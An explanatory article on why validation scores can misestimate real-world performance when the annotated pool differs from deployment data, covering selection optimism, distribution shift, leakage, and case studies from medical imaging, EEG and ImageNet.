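# Validation sets that do not match the test data: biased estimates of generalisation and how to reduce them

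## What does a validation score measure, and why is it normally trusted?

A validation set is a collection of labelled examples that developers keep out of training and use to judge a machine-learning model while they are still building it. In supervised learning, an algorithm receives inputs paired with correct answers, called labels, such as photographs paired with the names of the animals in them. From these it produces a rule for labelling new inputs. The rule can reproduce every training label and still do badly on other inputs, so developers need to measure its performance on examples that played no part in training. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes splitting data into training and test sets as the "one simple trick" on which the whole field depends.

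### Data sets, loss and risk

Developers usually shuffle their labelled examples, called the annotated pool, and split them into three parts. The algorithm fits the model's parameters, the numerical weights inside it, to the training set. Developers use the validation set to make choices during development, such as when to stop training or which of several models to keep. They reserve the test set for one measurement after every choice is final.

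Whether a dataset is a test set depends on how people use it. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, a textbook from the University of Copenhagen, gives the example of a developer who measures a model on the test set, dislikes the result, trains a neural network instead and keeps the network because it did better on the same test set. The test set has then become a second validation set. Many papers also use "test data" to mean the data on which people will eventually use the model, and a test set taken from the annotated pool may not resemble those data.

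The *loss* is a number that measures how bad a single prediction is. In classification it is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. When the prediction is a quantity, a common choice is the squared difference between prediction and truth. The right loss depends on the user. Seldin gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner. A missed fire costs the owner the house, while a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner for the fire brigade, so an error rate that counts both mistakes equally would be a poor guide for the owner.

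The *risk* of a model is its expected loss over a stated distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible pair of input and label. The annotated pool comes from the pool distribution, S, while the data on which people will use the model come from the target distribution, T. R_S and R_T denote the model's risks on these distributions. Nobody can observe a risk directly, since that would take endless labelled data, so developers compute an average loss over a finite set of examples, such as a validation score.

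### Early stopping and model selection

Validation scores have two main uses. The older textbook example is early stopping, which addresses overfitting in neural networks. Training runs through the training set many times, and each full pass is an epoch. The error on the training examples keeps falling, but at some point the error on unseen examples starts to rise, because the network has begun to fit accidents of its particular training set. Prechelt, in *Early Stopping*, describes a way to catch that point, which in its usual modern form runs as follows:

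1. Split the available examples into a training set and a validation set, for instance two to one.
2. Train on the training set only, and compute the average validation loss at regular intervals, for instance after every epoch or every fifth one.
3. Whenever the validation loss reaches a new low, save a copy of the weights. Such a copy is a checkpoint.
4. Stop once the validation loss has failed to improve for a set number of checks, the "patience", and return the best saved checkpoint.

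Khapra explains in the lecture slides *Early stopping* that, with a patience of p steps, training that stops at step k returns the model from step k − p.

Patience is necessary because real validation curves can have many local minima. Prechelt shows one, from a small network trained on a data set about glass, that passes through 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400, with the lowest point at epoch 205. Stopping soon after the first deep dip, at epoch 45, would have cut training time to roughly a seventh and raised the validation error by only 1.1%. Over 1,296 training runs on 12 problems, Prechelt found that slower stopping rules improved generalisation by about 4% on average and took about four times as long. Under any of these rules, training returns the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, so the choice of network depends on the validation set. Prechelt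 states that the procedure assumes the validation error is similar to the error in real use, and that the estimate is unbiased "if representative data is used".

Model selection applies the same idea across separate training runs. A developer trains M models on the same training set, varying the architecture, the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made in training) or the hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that the developer chooses and training does not change). The developer then keeps the model with the lowest average loss on the validation set. When labelled examples are scarce, cross-validation makes better use of them. The developer splits the examples into several folds, trains on all but one, measures the loss on the fold left out, repeats this until every fold has been left out once, and averages the losses. The developer then trains a final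 model on all the examples, using the settings with the lowest average loss.

In his lecture slides for a course on learning from data, Abu-Mostafa treats early stopping as a special case of model selection in which the candidates are the successive checkpoints of one run. This view is useful because it implies that choosing among epochs can go wrong in all the ways that choosing among models can.

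### Why the average is an unbiased estimate

Take a model f that is already fixed, and a validation set of K examples (x₁, y₁) to (x_K, y_K). Write ℓ for the loss and V(f) for the average loss of f on the validation set. The case for trusting V(f) takes two lines, with E for the expected value over all the validation sets that chance might have produced:

> E[V(f)] = (1/K) · Σ E[ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)] = R_S(f)
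>
> R_S(f) = R_T(f), **if S and T are the same distribution**

The top line holds because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, and each of the K expected values equals R_S(f) because every validation example comes from S. This requires f to be independent of the validation examples, which is why developers keep them out of training. The bottom line is an assumption that future data will look like the pool. The validation set cannot confirm this, because it contains only examples from S.

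Seldin explicitly assumes that the sampled examples are drawn independently from one distribution and that new examples come from that same distribution. If either assumption fails, the textbook's guarantees do not hold. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on text from The Wall Street Journal and then applied to Twitter, where accuracy can drop dramatically even though both are in English.

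Unbiased means correct on average, which is a weaker property than it sounds. A validation set of a single example gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate, and the estimate is always either 0% or 100%. Size is what makes the score useful. For a loss between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the validation loss of a fixed model lies within √(ln(2/δ) / 2K) of its risk on S. At 95% confidence that is about 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 1.4 points for 10,000. These are worst-case figures, and the typical miss is smaller. (Independence between the validation examples matters at this stage. Fifty near-copies of one photograph leave the average unbiased but carry little more information than one.)

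Trust in a validation score is justified when the data pool and future data share a distribution, because a large enough validation set then measures a fixed model's risk to any desired precision.

### Optimism from selection

The argument above applies to one model fixed in advance. Developers mostly report the score of whichever model did best on the validation set, and that score is too good on average. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bull's-eye by luck and be chosen. Similarly, the model with the lowest validation loss is chosen partly for its quality and partly because it happened to suit those K examples. The resulting error is *optimism from selection*.

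How large can it get? Each candidate's score has its own chance of misleading, and adding up those chances over M candidates gives a bound that holds for all of them at once, the winner included. With probability at least 1 − δ,

> R_S(f) ≤ V(f) + √(ln(M/δ) / 2K) for every candidate f.

Abu-Mostafa's slides give the same result as an error of order √(ln M / K), where M is the number of candidates and K is the number of validation examples. The error therefore grows slowly as candidates are added and shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The table uses the formula to show, at 95% confidence, the most by which the winner's validation error rate could understate its true error rate on the pool distribution, in percentage points.

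| Candidates, M | K = 1,000 | K = 10,000 | K = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 6.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 7.8 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

Going from one candidate to ten thousand only doubles the allowance. A hundredfold increase in validation examples cuts it to a tenth.

The formula applies when the candidates are fixed before anyone sees a validation score. When developers use earlier validation results to design each new model, the worst case is far larger, growing like √(M/K). The effect is usually smaller in practice, partly because the candidates are often similar. Seldin points out that similar models get lucky together, so a thousand near-identical models leave much less room for a fluke than a thousand unrelated ones.

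The effect of choosing a model by its validation score is easy to see on small data sets. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, generated artificial data with a computable true error, trained a classifier on a fixed set of 256 examples under many hyperparameter settings, and scored each setting on 100 random validation sets. Each setting's average score closely matched its true error, as the unbiasedness argument predicts. But when each validation set had only 64 examples, the settings that scored best on each set ranged from severely underfitting to severely overfitting, and their scores were strongly biased. With 256 validation examples, the best-scoring settings clustered much more tightly around the true optimum.

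Selection can make the chosen model worse, as well as making it look better than it is. Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of the same classifier on 13 benchmark data sets. One version had a single adjustable scale for all input features, and the other had a separate scale for each feature. The flexible version includes the simple one as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. On a heart-disease benchmark with 13 features, the flexible version reached a better value of the selection criterion after tuning (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but had a higher test error (22.8% against 16.7%). It was significantly better than the simple version on one of the 13 benchmarks.

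Cawley and Talbot also measured what happens when researchers tune hyperparameters once on all the data and only then split it to estimate the error. On all 13 benchmarks, this gave a lower error estimate than nested cross-validation, which repeats the tuning inside every fold. The difference ranged from 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, with only two hyperparameters to tune. The largest difference, on breast cancer data, is about five times the spread between the three classifiers they compared on that benchmark, so a reader could easily pick the wrong method. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) credits their paper mainly with establishing nested cross-validation as the standard remedy. When examples are plentiful, a fresh test set also avoids this bias.

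More recent theory suggests that the optimistic bias fades in large projects. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) treats the evaluation of several models on shared data as a race. The bias builds up early, while the models are close together, and becomes negligible once one has a clear lead.

More data does not reduce *mismatch bias*, the gap R_T minus R_S for a given model. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 5% on the pool distribution and 12% on the target distribution. A validation set of 1,000 examples will give an estimate around 5%, and one of 100,000 will give an estimate very close to 5%, so the developers will feel more confident in a figure that is seven points below the target error. A fresh test set from the same pool will also give about 5%, as will nested cross-validation. The standard precautions all address the difference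 between V(f) and R_S(f), not the seven-point difference between R_S(f) and R_T(f).

### Three ways the distributions can differ

If S and T can differ in any way, measurements on one give no information about the other. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example in which photographs of cats and dogs stay the same but every label flips, so that "cat" now means dog. No one could detect this change from the inputs alone. Researchers therefore assume that some part of the distribution stays the same. The probability of an input x together with its label y can be factored as p(x) · p(y | x) or as p(y) · p(x | y), where the bar means "given", and the three standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

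Under *covariate shift*, the input distribution p(x) differs between S and T, but the rule that links input to label, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs might be applied to cartoons of them. The pictures look quite different, but a cartoon cat is still labelled a cat. Covariate is the statistical term for an input feature.

Under *label shift*, the class frequencies p(y) change, but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x | y), stays the same. For example, suppose a model predicts a diagnosis from symptoms. If a disease becomes more common, more patients have it, but it still causes the same symptoms. Dive into Deep Learning suggests assuming label shift when the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms, and covariate shift when the input causes the label.

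Under *concept shift*, the relation p(y | x) itself changes. The chapter's example is soft drinks in the United States, where the correct name for the same drink varies by region. Job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness also change over time. Most such changes are gradual enough that developers can keep updating the existing model on recent data, but in an extreme case they can do little except collect new labels and train again.

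## How does a random split of an annotated pool come to differ from the real test data?

A random split gives every example in the annotated pool the same chance of landing in the validation set, so the training and validation sets differ only by chance. If 80% of the pool comes from one hospital, so does roughly 80% of each set. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, point out that a uniform draw from a single sample leaves no shift between the sets. Both sets therefore differ from the data in use in the same way, so the validation score does not reflect the difference, and splitting again with another random seed does not help. A data set from an independent study is a better check, but it can have the same flaw. For example, if patients with severe symptoms are hard to recruit, most studies will have too few of them.

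The validation score can miss the target risk in two ways, which add up:

> R_T(f) − E[V(f)] = (R_S(f) − E[V(f)]) + (R_T(f) − R_S(f))

*Leakage* means that information about the validation examples has reached the training set. It makes R_S(f) − E[V(f)] positive, so the validation score is too optimistic even for fresh data from the pool distribution. R_T(f) − R_S(f) is the mismatch bias. A careful split can remove leakage, but it cannot add kinds of data that the pool lacks.

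### Collection

Developers label the examples they can get easily, cheaply and legally, and those are rarely a fair sample of the data the model will be used on. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers who wanted to detect the disease from chest X-rays also needed images of people without it. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray*, a study from Lombardy, reports that most published papers took these from one public collection, whose patients were children aged 1 to 5 in Guangzhou. Where the COVID-19 images came from adults, a model could score well on a random validation split by telling adults from small children. Every adult X-ray in such a pool is labelled COVID-19, which would not be true in any adult clinic. Because p(y | x) differs between pool and clinic, this is concept shift, although the disease itself is the same in both.

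The way data is collected can also change the class frequencies. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the images were labelled pneumonia, compared with 1.0% in the Indiana University network. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while the Indiana images all came from outpatients. The difference between the two sites is partly label shift, but images of sicker patients taken on portable machines also look different.

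Dockès and colleagues explain how to tell which kind of shift a selection rule causes, with the example of a model that estimates tumour volume from a CT scan. If researchers discard noisy scans, the selection depends only on the image. The mix of images changes, but a given image still implies the same volume, so this is covariate shift. If patients who received a low dose of contrast agent are less likely to enter the data set, the selection depends on the dose, which alters how the tumour appears but is not an input to the model. The same image then implies a different volume in the pool than in the clinic, which is concept shift. In general, selection leaves p(y | x), the distribution of labels for a given input, unchanged when the input contains everything that links the selection to the label.

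### Time

Labelling takes time, and a model stays in use after its developers stop collecting data, so the annotated pool is nearly always older than the data the model is applied to. A random split mixes examples from different years, so the validation examples are, on average, as old as the training examples.

Which aspects of the data go out of date depends on the task. Dockès and colleagues mention changes in the population and new diagnostic codes in health records. When a hospital adopts new codes, the same patient file can need a different label, which is concept shift.

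Weather forecasting is closer to covariate shift. AI weather models learn from a few decades of past weather, and in a warming climate heat records over land now fall several times more often than they would in a stable one. The atmosphere reaches new states, but the physics that turns today's weather into next week's has not changed. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test of three AI models on weather that broke the local records for 1979 to 2017. The models underestimated how often records fell and by how much, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin.

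Van Velthoven and colleagues doubt that this proves a failure to extrapolate. Each of those models gave a single forecast close to the average of the possible outcomes, and even a perfect average forecast looks too low when it is scored only on occasions that turned out extreme. They used the weather of 2022 to test four newer AI systems that forecast a range of outcomes and whose training data ended between 2018 and 2021. These systems beat the leading physics-based system on heat and cold records at almost every lead time from two to ten days. For heat, their advantage grew as temperatures went further beyond the old record, partly because the physics-based system predicted too many extreme records. A model trained on an old pool can therefore cope with new conditions, but newer data is needed to show whether it does.

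### Groups

Leakage arises mainly because many pools contain groups of related records, such as scans of one patient, posts by one author or near-identical molecules. A random split spreads each group across the training and validation sets, so the model can get a validation record right by recognising the group and reproducing its label.

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) uses walking speed to show how a random split can differ from the real test data. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2, with ten records for each person. A model trained without the slow healthy walker or the fast patient will get both wrong, for an accuracy of about 50%. A *record-wise* split shuffles the records regardless of person, so the model is trained on about nine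 records at 0.4 metres per second, all of them healthy, and gets the tenth right. Its validation accuracy is 100%, but this doesn't measure how well it would classify a fifth person. A *subject-wise* split avoids this by keeping all of one person's records on the same side.

Saeb and colleagues compared record-wise and subject-wise cross-validation on 10,299 records of smartphone motion data from 30 people doing six activities. The record-wise error was about 2% however many people they included. The subject-wise error was 27% with two people and 9% with thirty, and levelled off at about 7% when they used thirty folds. In a separate simulation, where they could measure the true error on newly generated people, the subject-wise estimate was close to the true error and the record-wise estimate was far too low.

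They also reviewed 62 papers that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors, 28 of which had split their data by record. The median error was 5.6% in the papers that split by record and 13.0% in those that split by subject. The papers tackled different problems, so the splits may not explain the whole gap.

Some studies still split records at random when each person has contributed many of them. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, screened 95 papers on detecting schizophrenia from electroencephalography (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Researchers usually cut each recording into segments of a few seconds, so each person contributes many records. The median best accuracy was 97% in analyses with some form of leakage and 86% in analyses without. Six of the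 papers split the same data both by segment and by person, and their average accuracy fell from 99% to 88% when all of a person's segments were kept on the same side of the split.

Racz and Csukly then ran their own tests on three public data sets. With a recent EEG foundation model, a large network pretrained on thousands of hours of recordings, a leaky split raised accuracy by an average of 22.5 percentage points. On one data set, accuracy fell from 88.8% with leakage to 59.4% without it, which is not far above guessing.

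*Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* trained a classifier only to recognise people, without showing it any diagnoses. When the researchers replaced each predicted identity with that person's diagnosis, this separated depressed from healthy subjects perfectly. A classifier trained on diagnoses still did well under a subject-wise split, which keeps each person's data in only one set, so the data may also contain a real sign of depression.

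*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) sets out a dispute over subject-wise splitting that began in the peer review of the Saeb paper. Little argues that each person's records can cluster so tightly that leaving a person out gives the training and test sets different distributions. The model then does badly because its training set lacks a critical part of the pattern, and the subject-wise estimate is too pessimistic. The motion data partly support this. With two people, the model trains on one and predicts the other, and much of the 27% error disappears when it trains on more people.

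Little's defence of the record-wise split works only if future records come from the same clusters, which in practice means the same people. A diagnostic tool will be used on new people. Varoquaux concludes that the intended use should dictate the split, and that a tool for following known patients should be trained on their past records to predict later ones. Saeb and colleagues, in their reply, add that a record-wise split is wrong for that tool too, because the model is then trained on some of a patient's records made later than those it is tested on.

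Little also describes a problem that a subject-wise split cannot fix. If all the healthy people in a study happen to be younger than the patients, a model can diagnose by age, and the same pattern will appear on both sides of any split. The cause is a difference between the pool and the target data rather than leakage.

### Hospital transfer

The X-ray study by Zech and colleagues shows the same problem with hospitals instead of age. They trained a neural network on images from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and split the data so that no patient's images appeared on both sides. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

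Much of the 0.931 AUC came from recognising the hospital. Pneumonia was nearly thirty times as common in the Mount Sinai images as in the NIH images, and ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient was enough to give an AUC of 0.861. A network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time, helped by details such as the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient. Within a single hospital, where this cue does not help, the jointly trained model had an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

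To test the explanation, the researchers built five training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the cohorts differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
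| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the internal score and, broadly, the worse the result in Indiana. A developer who chose among these five models by internal score would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana. The Indiana figures are uncertain because that data set has only 39 pneumonia cases, but the experiment changes one factor at a time and the internal scores change as the explanation predicts.

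Moving a classifier to a new hospital can still cause failures that barely show in its average AUC. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them on images from Stanford Hospital. For one of the networks, the average AUC over eight findings fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. The decision thresholds, set on NIH validation data, transferred far worse. The network's sensitivity to fluid in the lungs, the share of true cases it flags, fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. It still ranked those patients well, but almost none of their scores crossed the threshold.

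The problem extends beyond images. *When Validation Fails* (Azam, 2025) predicted systolic blood pressure from hospital records. The model explained about 25% of the variation in the original database (R² = 0.248), but on records from other hospitals it did slightly worse than predicting the average for everyone (R² = −0.024).

Leakage and mismatch can occur together. If a developer had split the pooled X-rays image by image, the score would have been too high both because the model could recognise patients and because it could recognise hospitals. Splitting by patient would have removed only the first error, and the developer might have taken the lower score as proof that the evaluation was now sound.

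### Truncated range

A pool can also lack the extreme cases that matter most to users. Protein engineers measure how well known variants perform their function, called their fitness, and then want a model to find variants fitter than any they have measured. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, studied a benchmark where the training and validation variants came from the lower half of the fitness range and every variant in the deployment set was fitter than the fittest one in training.

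One study trained 48 versions of a network and ranked them by validation loss and by deployment loss. The rank correlation was −0.10, so validation loss was essentially useless for choosing a model. On the study's small-molecule tasks, several of which also involved a shift, the correlation was between 0.44 and 0.77. The networks that performed best in deployment were typically four times as wide as those with the lowest validation loss.

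*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) points out that a random split does not test extrapolation, because both sides contain similar extremes. It cites an AI weather model that was trained without the strongest tropical cyclones and could not forecast Category 5 storms. Given the better results on heat records, some models can evidently extrapolate beyond a truncated pool, but a validation set with the same gap cannot show which ones.

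Selecting sequences by fitness truncates the range of labels, which is a form of label shift. If the sequence fully determines the fitness, it is also covariate shift. The more serious problem is that the pool and target do not overlap. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart-failure data set that contains only men, which no reweighting can make representative of women.

### Selective annotation

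When labels are expensive, developers often use *active learning*, in which a model selects the unlabelled examples expected to improve it most, usually those with the least confident predictions, and annotators label only these. The annotated pool then has a larger share of hard examples than the real test data. A validation set drawn at random from this pool is also harder, so its score usually underestimates performance on the test data, whereas leakage tends to inflate the score.

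Suppose a model is unsure about 1,000 of 10,000 inputs and gets 30% of these wrong, while it gets 4% of the other 9,000 wrong. Its overall error rate is 6.6%. If annotators label only the 1,000 uncertain inputs, a validation set drawn from them will give an error rate of about 30%. Comparisons between models will also be biased, because these inputs are hard for the model used to select them and may be easier for another model.

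Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) prove in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* that the plain average loss over actively chosen examples is in general a biased estimate of the risk, and observe that almost all active learning research uses it anyway. The shift is covariate shift, because the model chooses examples based on their inputs and the labels of the chosen examples are as reliable as any others. It is unusually easy to correct, since the developer can record the probability of choosing each example and weight the losses accordingly. The correction fails for examples that the selection rule could never have chosen.

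### Shared annotation errors

The same annotators, following the same guidelines, usually label both the training and validation sets in a random split. If they make a systematic mistake, a model that learns the mistake gets a better validation score than one that does not. This is concept shift, because the pool's labels follow a different rule from the one users want.

*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) describes a regression task in which every target in the training and validation sets has a random amount between 0 and 1 added to it. If all amounts are equally likely, the model with the best validation score will predict about 0.5 too high, and the validation set will not reveal the error.

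Errors that fall at random on all classes are less harmful. With c classes, and a probability η that an annotator replaces the true label with one of the others at random, Toner and Storkey relate the error rate on noisy labels, R^η, to the true error rate R:

> R^η = R · (1 − cη/(c − 1)) + η

With ten classes and 20% of validation labels wrong, a model with a true error rate of 5% has a measured error rate of about 24%, and one with a true error rate of 10% has a measured rate of about 28%. The measured rates are far too high, but the better model still has the lower one, so such a validation set can be useful for early stopping.

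Systematic labelling errors can make a worse model score higher than a better one. Suppose annotators label 60% of wolves as dogs. A model that classifies every wolf as a dog scores 60% on the wolves in the validation set, while a model that identifies every wolf correctly scores 40%.

Annotation rules can differ between sites without anyone making a mistake. In the study by Zech and colleagues, the software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility, a looser rule than at the other two sites. A model that learns this rule does well on Mount Sinai validation data but flags pneumonia too often where doctors apply a stricter one.

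Poor labels in the pool can also make a model look worse than it is. Chapagai and colleagues tested their NIH-trained networks at two hospitals in Hanoi as well as at Stanford. Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, whereas the Hanoi labels were the consensus of five radiologists. The network whose AUC had fallen at Stanford averaged 0.829 over ten findings at NIH and 0.893 in Hanoi, which the researchers consider consistent with cleaner labels. Easier images may explain part of the gain, because the Hanoi set contained only standard back-to-front views, while 38% of the NIH test images were front-to-back.

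## How large is the error, and in which direction does it run?

One of the chest X-ray networks that Chapagai and colleagues tested did worse at Stanford, and better in Hanoi, than at the hospital whose data it was trained on. A mismatch between validation and test data can therefore make the validation score too high or too low. Under covariate shift, one formula gives the size and direction of the bias.

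### The covariance formula

Covariate shift changes only how common each input x is, and the *importance weight* w(x) measures that change. It is the density of x under T divided by its density under S, so an input that is three times as common in use as in the pool has a weight of 3. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) gives the standard first step, which rewrites the target risk as an average over the pool:

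> R_T(f) = E_S[w(x) · ℓ]

The average weight over the pool is exactly 1, because the weights turn one probability distribution into another and both have a total probability of 1. Multiplying R_S by the average weight therefore changes nothing, and subtracting it gives

> R_T(f) − R_S(f) = E_S[w · ℓ] − E_S[w] · E_S[ℓ] = Cov_S(w, ℓ)

The mismatch bias is the covariance, over the pool, between the weight and the loss, so it is positive when inputs with high weights also tend to have high losses. If the model errs most on inputs that are more common in use than in the pool, the validation score is too optimistic. Ulichney and Coston (2026) warn about this for clinical prediction tools in *Beyond the Training Distribution*. If the model errs most on inputs that are less common in use, the score is too pessimistic, as when active learning has filled the pool with difficult examples. Sugiyama,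 Krauledat and Müller (2007) note in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* that ordinary cross-validation is also no longer unbiased under covariate shift.

A covariance equals the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. The bias therefore depends on how far the inputs have shifted (the spread of w), how much the loss varies (the spread of ℓ) and how strongly the two are correlated. A large shift causes no bias if the loss is uncorrelated with the weights. The bias does not depend on the number of validation examples, K.

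The formula also requires every input that occurs in use to have some chance of occurring in the pool, since computing w would otherwise mean dividing by zero. For the women missing from the heart-failure data set in the previous section, the pool contains no information about the loss, so the bias could have any size or direction.

### A worked example

Suppose that 90% of the pool is easy cases and 10% is hard cases, while the target data are split evenly between the two. Each easy case then has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each hard case has a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5.

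| | Error on easy cases | Error on hard cases | Pool error | Target error | Mismatch bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 40% | 5.8% | 21.0% | 15.2 |
| Model B | 5% | 20% | 6.5% | 12.5% | 6.0 |

Model A's pool error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%, and its target error is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 40% = 21%. With only two kinds of case, the covariance is the rise in the share of hard cases times the extra error on them, which is 0.4 × 38 = 15.2 points for A and 0.4 × 15 = 6.0 points for B. A developer who selects by validation score will pick A, although its error in use is 8.5 points higher than B's.

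With 1,000 validation examples, the standard error of A's score is about 0.7 points, so the usual 95% interval is roughly 4% to 7%. The whole interval is far below the target error of 21%, and the bias is about twenty times the standard error.

A larger validation set makes the developer more likely to choose the worse model, A. With 1,000 examples, B scores higher by chance about a quarter of the time, assuming that the two models' mistakes within each kind of case are unrelated. With 10,000 examples, the developer picks A about 98% of the time.

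A small shift is enough to reverse the ranking, because A is the better model only while hard cases make up less than about 13% of the target data, and the pool already has 10%. If the target data contained no hard cases, the validation score would be too low by 3.8 points for A and 1.5 for B, but A would still be the right choice. Reweighting the validation examples can correct the error here because the pool contains both easy and hard cases, as a later section explains.

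### The same photographs, three accuracies

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) show that the bias runs in both directions on real data. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers. The team collected new candidate photographs from the same website and a similar period, then asked at least ten crowd workers whether each one showed its supposed subject. They used these candidates to build three new test sets of 10,000 images, which differed in how often workers had selected the images. They also removed wrongly labelled images by hand, so the sets differ mainly in which photographs they contain.

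| New test set | Average share of workers who selected the image | Average change in accuracy from the original validation set (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Meant to match the original | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Images with a share of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Images selected most often | 0.93 | +2.1 |

Random sampling accounts for only about one point in either direction. Scores on the first and last sets differ by nearly fourteen points, although all the photographs came from the same source and were labelled under the same instructions. Even a careful attempt to collect the same data again can therefore produce a score far from the original.

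### When the labelling rule changes

Under concept shift, the bias has a second term. Write L_S(x) for the model's expected loss on input x when the label follows the pool's rule, and L_T(x) for its expected loss when the label follows the target's rule. Then

> R_T(f) − R_S(f) = Cov_S(w, ℓ) + E_T[L_T(x) − L_S(x)]

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, use the same split, though they write the first term as a difference between two averages. The second term can be positive or negative, and it can be large even when the inputs have not shifted. Pool labels and unlabelled target inputs are enough to estimate the first term, but estimating the second requires labels from the target.

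The two terms can offset each other, and so can changes in different groups of people. Singh and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts hospital readmission with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another. Overall accuracy drops by only two points, but it could drop much more for one group of patients.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give an example where the second term dominates. They trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job, and deliberately left out education. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, so people with the same recorded details have different chances of being employed in the two states. Their method attributed much of the drop in accuracy to this difference. When they retrained on West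 Virginia data with education included, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

Whether a shift is covariate or concept shift thus depends partly on which inputs the model receives. When the data included education, the states differed largely in their inputs, and the model could handle that. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that concept shift is common in tabular data because important variables are often missing, whereas people label a given image much the same way everywhere. The covariance term alone is therefore more reliable for photographs than for hospital or census records.

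Reducing one term can also enlarge the other. Cai and colleagues examined a satellite-image classifier trained to make its internal features similar in the pool and the target. This reduced the loss from shifted features but increased the loss from a changed relation between features and labels, and the classifier did no better on the target than one trained in the ordinary way.

### Level error and order error

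A mismatched validation set can give a score far from the target risk (the wrong *level*) or rank the candidates incorrectly (the wrong *order*). Level matters when someone reports the score or compares it with a safety threshold. If the rule in the worked example were to release no model with an error rate above 10%, both models, including B, the better one, would pass on validation data but exceed the limit in use.

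For selection, only the order matters. The difference between two models' target risks is

> R_T(A) − R_T(B) = [R_S(A) − R_S(B)] + Cov_S(w, ℓ_A − ℓ_B)

In the worked example this is −0.7 + 9.2 = 8.5 points. If both models had the same bias, the last term would be zero and the developer would choose correctly, however wrong both scores were. The developer chooses the wrong model when the models make their mistakes in different places and the gap between their biases is larger than the gap between their validation scores and runs in the opposite direction.

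Public-health surveys, where the same mathematics applies, show how much the two kinds of error can differ. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) gives the error of an average from a self-selected sample as the covariance between being in the sample and the quantity measured, divided by the fraction of the population sampled. In *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) compared two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with government records. One, run through Facebook, had about 25,000 responses a week and overstated the share of adults vaccinated by a median of 39 percentage points. The other, a telephone survey with about 2,700 responses, was off by 16 points. They calculated that the Facebook survey was about as accurate as a random sample of two people.

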